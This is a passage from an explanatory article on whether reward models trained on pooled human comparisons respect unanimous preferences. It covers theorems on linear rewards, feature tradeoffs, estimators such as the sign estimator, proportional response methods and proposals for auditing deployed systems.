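In these proofs, the researchers fix the model first, then build a set of options on which it fails. The set grows with the model, from 8 options for polynomials of degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. A large enough network could give every option in any given set its ideal score, and by the Borda argument those scores would preserve unanimous preferences. So the theorems show that no fixed model size preserves unanimous preferences on every dataset, but they aren't evidence that large models fail on typical datasets.

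Whether a reward model preserves a unanimous preference also depends on its features. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. One arises when the features can't distinguish two responses, so both get the same reward even if everyone prefers one of them. The other arises from cycles in the pooled preferences, which no set of scores can reproduce. Richer features reduce the first part but expose more cycles. In experiments that included three real preference datasets, the total loss from both parts was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

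Cycles don't by themselves prevent a reward model from preserving unanimous preferences. The housemates' majority preferences over the garden plans form a cycle, yet the unrestricted reward model still ranked c above d. Developers who choose the features with the best overall fit may therefore merge responses that everyone ranks in the same order, just to avoid cycles that would have left those unanimous rankings intact.

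### Evenly spread comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy found that changing the data can help when using a larger model doesn't. In the example with four replies, every comparison paired a more detailed reply with a less detailed one that was no more accurate. Nobody compared a short, accurate reply with a long, inaccurate one.

They proved that a linear reward respects every unanimous preference, including those about responses outside the data, if three conditions hold:

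- The comparisons cover all directions in the space of features evenly.
- The two responses in each comparison are equally far apart.
- At least two people have preferences that point in different directions.

The loss function must also meet some mild conditions, which the Bradley-Terry loss does. To see why the result holds, suppose some change that everyone welcomes lowers the fitted reward. Tilting the reward's weights towards that change, without changing their length, would bring them closer to every person's weights. With evenly spread data, this would lower the loss on each person's comparisons, so the original weights can't have minimized the loss.

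If the distances vary with direction, unanimity can fail again. Developers can correct this by rescaling each comparison. Covering all directions evenly is much harder, because a language model can have thousands of features and developers may have to reweight the data or collect more. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons are enough. The result also applies only to linear rewards.

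### Principles as voters

These theorems matter only if unanimous preferences occur. They rarely do in a large group, for the same reason that few policies leave nobody worse off. If each rater independently has a 90 per cent chance of choosing the more popular response, all 10 raters in a group choose it only 35 per cent of the time.

Hollender and Kraiczy therefore treat the principles behind the comparisons, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, as the voters. With three principles, agreement should be fairly common. A reward model that violated unanimity would give a higher reward to the less helpful, less honest and more harmful of two responses, which is hard to defend on any view.

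But the three reasons for respecting agreement among people, which are their welfare, their consent and their control over their own lives, don't apply to principles such as helpfulness and honesty. A response can also be better on every listed principle while all users like it less, perhaps because it lectures them. A reward model that respects unanimity among the principles then overrides unanimity among the users. The boiler example had the same structure, with criteria in place of people.

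### How common are violations?

Ge and colleagues emphasise that their results are theoretical, and Hollender and Kraiczy's are too. Neither paper measures how often all raters agree in a published dataset or reports a violation in a language model's reward model. The theorems show that violations are possible, but not how often they occur.

The closest evidence comes from Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They estimated a linear reward function for each participant in four studies. In the studies on allocating kidneys and distributing donated food, people differed mostly in how strongly they felt, but they wanted different things in the studies on self-driving car accidents and language models' responses. Unanimity is therefore probably more common in the first two areas, although the researchers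 didn't count unanimous choices.

The study of language models' responses included 2,387 people. When Wojtowicz and colleagues simulated the usual pooled training, some participants ended up worse off than if the system had chosen between responses at random. If random choice were the default policy, the trained model would fail the unanimity test, even though almost any developer would call it an improvement.

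They also proved that if rewards are linear and the system faces the same mix of questions as in training, each person fares exactly as well, on average, as if the system answered every question by copying the choice of a randomly picked rater. This is consistent with Ge and colleagues' result, even though a random rater would never go against a unanimous preference, because the two procedures are equivalent only across all questions taken together. The trained model can do worse than a random rater on a question where everyone agrees and make up for it on others.

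### Newer ways of combining comparisons

Some recent methods have other goals but also affect unanimity. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) want the reward model to rank responses by people's average utility. They show that the Bradley-Terry loss can give too little weight to people with strong preferences. In their example, 70 per cent of people prefer one option by a utility gap of 1, and 30 per cent prefer the other by a larger gap. Even if the larger gap is 10, the fitted reward favours the first option, although its average utility is 2.3 lower.

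The sign estimator counts how many comparisons the reward model ranks the wrong way round and ignores the size of the gap, so a tiny difference that everyone agrees on counts as much as a large one. In a test with simulated people modelled on real users, the estimator disagreed with the population's average preferences on 8 per cent of comparisons, compared with 12 per cent for the standard method.

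The guarantee requires people's utilities to be spread symmetrically around the average. The sign estimator then recovers the order of average utility, which respects unanimity just as a sum does. In the 70–30 example, which isn't symmetric, the estimator would make the same mistake as the standard method because it also follows the majority.

Without symmetry, unanimity isn't guaranteed either. If people choose without noise and compare every pair equally often, minimising the number of wrongly ranked comparisons is the same as using the Kemeny rule, a voting method that picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements. Ge and colleagues showed that the Kemeny rule can violate unanimity when the ranking must come from a linear reward.

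Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, address a different complaint, that a system that maximises the fitted reward always gives the response 51 per cent of people prefer, even if the other 49 per cent prefer another. Their method makes the system vary its responses, so that each option's probability is at least some fraction of the share of people who rank it first. It estimates the possible shares from pooled comparisons, without using information about who made them. They prove that if everyone prefers one option to another, the method also favours the first.

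However, a system can respect unanimous preferences between single responses and still follow a policy that everyone likes less than another. Suppose Ana's favourite menu gives her a reward of 10 and Ben 0, Ben's favourite gives him 10 and Ana 0, and a compromise gives them 9 each. A fully proportional system serves each favourite half the time, so both have an expected reward of 5. Both would rather have the compromise every day, but the system never serves it because neither ranks it first. Loosening the proportionality requirement would allow the system to serve the compromise some of the time.

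### Auditing a deployed system

The theorems don't show how a particular system behaves, so some researchers want to test systems directly. Bachmann and colleagues propose treating a deployed AI system as a voting rule, with people's preferences as its input and its behaviour as its output. Auditors could then measure how well the system meets conditions such as respect for unanimity, and regulators could use the results alongside existing checks.

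An and Du (2026) review similar work on voting rules in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*. Researchers have generated many sets of preferences, some from realistic distributions, and counted how often a rule breaks each condition. In one study covered by the review, neural networks learned to copy a standard voting rule's winners but often broke conditions that the rule satisfies. Training the networks directly on the conditions worked better than showing them more examples. An and Du list guarantees for trained systems as an open problem.

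Auditors can't tell from the name of the loss function alone whether a reward model preserves unanimous preferences. An and Du's summary table lists the Bradley-Terry loss as satisfying the Pareto principle, which is true for unrestricted rewards but not for linear ones.

A simple audit of unanimity would take pairs of responses that all raters ranked the same way, leave them out of training, and count how many the reward model reverses. With few raters per pair, many of these pairs would look unanimous even though the wider population is divided. If one person in ten disagrees with the popular choice, five randomly chosen raters will still all choose it 59 per cent of the time. An auditor who checks 300 randomly chosen pairs and finds no reversals can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 1 per cent. Even a lower rate could still be a problem, because a system trained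 against the reward model will tend to produce the responses that the model scores too highly.
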